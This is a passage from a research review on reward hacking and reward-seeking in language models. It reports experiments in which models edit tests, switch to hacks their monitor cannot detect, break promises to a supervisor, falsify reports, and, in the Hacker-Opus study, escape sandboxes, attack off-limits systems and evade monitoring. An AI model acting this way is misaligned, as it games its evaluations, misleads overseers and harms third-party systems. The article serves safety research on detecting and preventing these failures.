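Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its comparison model also drifted towards misbehaviour. The documents may also explain part of the effect, because they made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b more misaligned before any reward training, a result MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined documents and prompts, gpt-oss-120b became less misaligned than before.

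I think this is good evidence that learning to hack can affect a model's other behavior, and some evidence that the effect usually isn't strong. The models were probably smaller than Anthropic's, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger ones might show more of the effect.

When trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02), Olmo 32B still learned to hack, but, unexpectedly, its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Models trained without the penalty wrote openly about the hack and misbehaved more on the other tests. A penalty that makes a model look better on such tests may also make its hacking harder to notice.

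Experiments on models' internal activity give some evidence that hacking and dishonesty are linked. Researchers can find a direction in this activity that distinguishes hacking from honest work, then push the activity along it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), pushing towards hacking made a model less honest while it wrote short stories, and pushing the other way made it more honest, though the effect was smaller.

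### Repairing the environment

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole. An agent that has no access to the tests can't edit them, and Gui's models could not copy an answer that wasn't there. Closing the loophole changes what earns a reward, so it works regardless of what the model has learned about the grader.

But someone has to find the loophole before they can repair the environment, and the repair doesn't remove a habit the model already has, as the futile searches in Gui's tests show. Good character training doesn't seem to be a substitute either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow particular rules or values, but it still learned to hack when a flawed environment rewarded hacking.

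### Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects

When a developer can't close every loophole, a monitor can read the samples and flag suspicious ones, which then lose their reward. This works well if the monitor catches every kind of hack, but any kind it misses still earns full reward, and training shifts probability towards it.

Ward and colleagues showed that the score and the intended task can diverge, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers into a formula that reached a target and return both its solution and the test for it. A solution earned full reward if it passed the returned test, so the model could also earn that reward by tampering with the test or the problem. A monitor detected only one kind of tampering.

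Without intervention, the model used the detectable hack most of the time. With a penalty on flagged samples, it stopped using that hack entirely and used an undetected one in about 26% of its outputs. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen a hacking rate of zero. The size of the penalty made little difference. Discarding flagged samples instead of penalising them had a similar result in a set of simpler tasks.

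Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in ordinary training. Their monitors were simple programs with fixed blind spots. They do cite cases in which models, including one that Anthropic had deliberately trained to seek reward, learned to get past language-model judges.

### Permitting the hack during training

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the hack or allows it, then removes the instruction when people use the model. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that a model trained this way on demonstrations of test hacking did not learn to hack.

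One explanation is that the instruction permitting the hack already makes it likely, so training has less to change. Suppose a model hacks 5% of the time without permission and 90% with it. In the policy gradient, each sampled hack raises its own logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability, which is 0.95 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. What the model learns may also depend on the instruction being present.

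The evidence for inoculation prompting is encouraging but mixed. In the arithmetic game, the best of several prompts reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model improved less at the real task than it did with Ward and colleagues' method. When only half of the training prompts allowed hacking, the two approaches did equally well. Inoculation prompting needs no monitor during training, but the developer must know roughly which hacks to permit.

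### Confining the hack to removable parameters

That proposed method is called GRAFT. It uses a monitor without letting the monitor affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. The developer adds two small sets of new parameters, called the *retain* and *forget* adapters, to a frozen model and trains as follows:

1. The model generates samples with both adapters switched on, and the grader scores them as usual.
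2. A sample that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters.
3. A flagged sample updates only the forget adapter, with double the usual strength.
4. In between, the retain adapter trains alone on a similar task that offers no hacks.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

In the arithmetic game, the complete model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its outputs. Deleting one adapter reduced hacking of every kind to almost zero. On a version of the game that made hacking impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The separation mattered, because when both adapters learned from every sample, deleting one still left a hacking rate of about 22%.

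The undetected hacks never appeared in this experiment, probably because the model was already earning full reward from the detectable hack, so exploring could not have increased its reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some simpler tasks the model used undetected hacks throughout training and the deletion still removed most of them.

A larger test of GRAFT trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks. The original model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained on data with every hack removed. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The test used supervised training with one run per method, and developers don't always want a model to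 ignore an explicit instruction.

GRAFT often improved the intended skill less than a penalty did, perhaps because the model stored some of that skill in the adapter that the developer deletes. If the complete model comes to hack in every sample, it produces no honest work to learn from. The reward training covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters that answered in a single turn, so GRAFT's value for long agent tasks is unknown.

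Other methods try to discourage hacking without a monitor. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained on coding tasks replaced the tests with its own in 49.8% of its answers. Penalising how its behaviour changed suppressed this and kept the gain in accuracy. Pushing a model's internal activity away from hacking also reduced it in coding and in ordinary written tasks. Unlike repairing the environment, these methods leave the reward for hacking in place.

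## Does the model come to pursue the reward itself?

A program can exploit a faulty reward without knowing that there is one. The CoastRunners program had no concept of a reward and simply repeated moves that had scored well. Language models, however, have read about graders and test suites, so they can work out what a grader probably checks and act on the conclusion. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses four cases to distinguish it from reward hacking:

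| | Works out what the grader rewards | Doesn't think about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour that scores highly | writes the expected test results into the code after concluding that this will score well | the boat circling its lagoon |
| Intended behaviour | solves the problem properly because a grader would probably catch a cheat | solves the problem properly |

The two cases in the bottom row look identical from outside, but the model could behave differently in each as soon as it believes that the grader rewards something else. It therefore matters which case reward training tends to produce.

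### Reward as a rule for updating weights

Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not automatically make reward the learner's goal. Sam Ringer made a similar case in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*.

In the 17 × 6 example, the model reads the prompt and writes "102". The grader's score of 1 goes to the training program, which uses it to set the size and direction of an update. The model never receives the score as input, and nobody needs to run the grader after training. The update strengthens whatever computation produced "102", which might be multiplication, a memorised table, or a guess about what the grader accepts.

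This is correct for every algorithm in common use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues think reward-seeking is a serious problem, and their paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites Turner for the point that a model can reliably score well without any internal representation of reward. But that point only shows that models don't automatically pursue reward. An update can also strengthen a guess about the checker, and if such guesses help the model score well, training will make them more common.

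### Why training might select for it anyway

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) turn this into a general argument. They predict which patterns of thought a trained model will have from how far each pattern leads to behaviour that gets it reinforced and how likely the pattern was to begin with. They use "motivation" to mean only a description that helps predict what the model does, so a tendency to close every bracket would count.

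Training could make a rare pattern common even if samples with that pattern pass only slightly more often. Suppose a model considers its grader in one sample out of 1,000, and that those samples pass 45% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If training keeps only the correct samples, the odds that a sample considers the grader rise by a factor of only 0.45/0.40, or 1.125. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If the habit is either present on all prompts or absent from all of them, each further prompt multiplies the odds by 1.125, and the habit becomes more likely than not after 59 prompts, or after 118 if it starts at one sample in a million.

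Real habits carry over only partly from one prompt to another, so the exact numbers mean little. But training reinforces a trick for one kind of problem only on that kind, while it reinforces a habit that helps a little everywhere on every problem. *Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominant, however improbable it is at the start. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor.

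The 5-point advantage is the weak point, because thinking about the grader doesn't always help. If the grader accepts exactly the work that the developers intended, a model that just does the work will pass as often as one that thinks about the grader, and the odds won't change. Højmark and colleagues also note that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. An advantage is most likely when the grader has flaws, or when thinking about the tests helps the model find solutions sooner.

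There is some direct evidence that thinking about the grader, or something closely tied to it, helped one current model earn reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to hack from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

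Even if the advantage is real, other habits may share it. Checking one's work also raises the pass rate on nearly every prompt, and it was probably far more common to begin with. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting, for instance, may let a model with the intended motivations score nearly as well as one that chases the reward.

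The starting model also matters, because a reward can act only on what the model samples. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about motivations. Geodesic, a research group that studies what a model is like before heavy reward training, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which habits that start out common become even more common relative to others. The same effect widened A's lead over B in the 17 × 6 example. It would reinforce well-established habits, whether good or bad.

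### Measuring the pressure on a trait

So far, the debate over whether models come to pursue the reward itself has mostly been between plausible stories. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to replace those stories with measurements. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework that breaks down changes in a trait's frequency during training into the pressures that cause them. The team tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

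The numbers matter because a model can come to consider its grader more often for different reasons. Considering the grader might help it pass, in which case a developer should look for flaws in the grader. Or the habit might just tend to occur in long answers, which pass more often for other reasons. Repairing the grader would then change nothing, and the habit might be harmless. Apollo Research wants to identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause and not only the symptom.

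### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can read a model's reasoning to find out whether it seeks reward. In an example from OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4.

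Højmark and colleagues chose these transcripts because they are striking, and a model's reasoning is an unreliable measure of whether it pursues the reward. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in about 31% of transcripts but aimed their final action at satisfying it in about 40%. A model can also act as its grader would like for reasons unrelated to the grader.

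A reward-seeker differs from other models in how it would behave if its beliefs about the grader changed. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader cause changes in its behaviour. To measure this, they needed to change only those beliefs.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 was given a prompt in which the grader and the users preferred different code, it treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code that users preferred. The team instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbook pages, written as if the grader's preference were already known. The documents described what the grader and the users liked but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour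 to copy.

Seeing a model act on a single belief about what its grader likes isn't enough to show that it pursues the reward itself. In a preliminary experiment, one model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes may infer that users like it too, and do it to please them.

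The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If G is the grader, D the opposing party and f the coding style, then

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

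The first and second terms are how often the first and second copies use list comprehensions. If those rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model follows the users instead, and near zero if it ignores both.

The team uses log-odds for comparisons between tasks, replacing each rate p with ln(p/(1 − p)), because rates near 0 or 100% have little room to move. A rise from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 to the log-odds, while a rise from 1% to 5% adds 1.65.

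### The grader gap during o3's training

The team applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run for o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the model that OpenAI released. The team used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned a separate copy for every pair of parties, in both directions and for each style, which made 36 copies per checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

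On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or the EU. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise. It was smaller and less certain on two other tasks, one of which used more realistic programming exercises.

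Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, and the flat results for the other pairs don't fully exclude this. If a model slightly favours the grader from the start and is indifferent between everyone else, better absorption would widen only the gaps that involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. Differences in how convincing the documents were can't explain it either, since every checkpoint was given the same ones.

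A preference for quotation marks or loops is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the two were reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

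| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap, in points | Gap, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so it did not learn to lie from reading that lying pays. Documents saying that the grader rewards task completion left the rate roughly unchanged, while documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its word. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

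At the late checkpoint, the model became honest when the grader wanted honesty, but documents in which OpenAI's leadership wanted it made almost no difference. A second test, in which the model must either falsify a regulatory report or face negative consequences, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

The documents described situations much like the promise test, which makes the belief easy to apply. Højmark and colleagues found that in more complicated environments, models often failed to recall what they had learned. The results are good evidence that reward training can increase reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about how much it usually does, because they come from one training run and mostly from short tasks.

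The released model later went through safety training. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who has examined o3's reasoning thinks the biggest open question is how much later training removes the habit and how much it only hides it. The researcher believes the habit was "definitely not completely undone".

### Models whose aims are known

To test the new measure on cases where the answer was known, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party every time. For list comprehensions, for example, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points between the grader and the users.

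The result was less clear for the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well. Training did move it towards the users, as expected, so the measure seems more reliable for detecting changes in a model than for ranking its preferences at one moment.

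A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with a reward to hack coding tests. They had learned to edit the test files. These are the grader gaps for list comprehensions:

| Model | Average over three opposing parties | Against users only |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 29 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | 86 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 0 points |
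| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | 15 points | 7 points |

The documents contained nothing about test files, so the reward-hacking models had learned something broader than how to edit them. Redwood Research had also judged, before seeing these figures, that its gpt-oss model became reward-seeking more readily than its Kimi model.

### A null result on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is well suited to repeating the study because its developers published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards. vigji (2026) tried this during a course on AI safety research and reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate.

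One possible explanation is that Olmo's training never made reward-seeking worthwhile. By the selection argument, we would expect this if a run's tasks are narrow or its graders are hard to fool, and o3's run may have had broader tasks and graders that were easier to fool. The Olmo 3 models that Golechha and colleagues trained in hackable environments did learn to hack. This suggests examining the environments before the architecture, although hacking is not the same as reward-seeking.

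Model families also differ. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. It reports unexpected difficulty in getting Qwen 3 models to hack through reward training. In supervised experiments, gpt-oss models extended hacking to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Differences in reward-seeking can also be large. Even after Kimi K2.5 was trained to hack, its gap was less than half of the original gpt-oss model's.

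The measurement may instead have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup was poor. The concepts in the documents also have to match the model's own, and an Olmo model is less likely than o3 to have a clear concept of OpenAI's leadership or its graders.

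So the "No" in the title of vigji's post is too firm as a general answer about Olmo. But the result does count against a claim made two days later by Meinke, a co-author of the July study, who wrote that capable models in general are now "pretty convergently reward-seeking". The published measurements show a large effect in two OpenAI models, a small one in Kimi K2.5 after training to hack, and none in Olmo 3.

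### Training a reward-seeker on purpose

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its researchers let a model reward hack during training. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus (one of the company's larger models), on 80 environments they knew to be hackable, all taken from Anthropic's real training runs. They think a real run might plausibly produce a similar model without serious efforts to prevent and detect hacking.

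The model learned to hack, as expected, and then went much further in tests. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its environment and attacked off-limits computer systems to get an answer key, even after describing one of the targets as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to give dangerous advice when that would satisfy a grader, and to evade monitoring so it could cheat. Its reasoning during these episodes focused strongly on satisfying the grader or scoring well.

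Hacker-Opus appeared aligned whenever there was no obvious grader, or no way to score highly by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the task in hand. They call it a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", where an episode is a single attempt at a task. This pattern is more specific than the misbehaviour on unrelated tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025.

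These limits explain why ordinary alignment evaluations missed the problem. They usually give a model a chance to do harm and record whether it does. Hacker-Opus has no reason to do harm that earns it nothing. The tests that exposed it offered a score that it could reach only by breaking rules. An evaluation with an obvious grader that rewards good behaviour would also fail, but because a reward-seeker would behave well to pass.

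The findings also only partly support a common prediction, shared by Meinke, that competent reward-seekers will misbehave as soon as they predict that graders are absent, hackable or imperfect. Hacker-Opus did misbehave when graders were hackable, but it behaved well when there was no clear grader, presumably because earlier training had given it decent habits and nothing competed with them. This is reassuring for everyday conversation, but much less so for agents, whose work nearly always comes with tests to pass or a result to deliver.

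The discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* records that some researchers had called o3 "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found its reasoning about reward less worrying for that reason. A model that cares only about its current score has no reason to deceive its developers for months to carry out a long-term plan. But the Anthropic experiment shows that a model can do a lot of harm within one episode if it has access to real systems.

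The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack, so the extra training must have caused the change. This comparison can't show whether the cause was the hackable environments or simply a great deal more reinforcement learning. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible factor in recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Meinke attributes one of these, the Hugging Face incident, to reward-seeking rather than to a model repeating hacks that had earned it reward. Meinke argues that breaking into that company's systems was surely never rewarded in training, so the model must have worked out for itself that doing so would score well. A narrower habit of searching for answers wherever they might be, which Gui observed in nearly every leading coding model, would also explain the incident.

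### Rewarding the traits that people want

If training strengthens whatever leads to reward, developers can also use it to strengthen good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of realistic situations, in areas such as health, science and education, that call for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk or willingness to accept correction. They trained models with a reward for showing these traits, then tested them on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. The models outperformed a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on over 80% of the benchmarks.

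OpenAI did not publish details of its environments or data. In December, Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and data they generated themselves. They trained gpt-oss-20b with GRPO on only about 51,000 samples (100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 samples per prompt). The model improved in areas the training had not covered and on general alignment benchmarks. It was also more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character.

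Results on two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. The first explanation would limit the method to developers who can write better scenarios than those the model has already learned from. The second could just mean that the benchmarks are too easy.

These results don't settle what the model has learned. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) distinguishes training that changes a model's actions from training that changes its motivations. In this framework, a high reward makes the model more skilled at a behaviour and also strengthens the motivation behind it. A reward for truthfulness raises benchmark scores whether the model tells the truth because it is truthful or because it has noticed a grader for truthfulness, but it strengthens truthfulness in the first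 case and attention to graders in the second.

Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that this difference matters. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. If that result holds up, a developer would do better to reward good traits before heavy training on tests and scores, while the model still has other reasons for behaving well.
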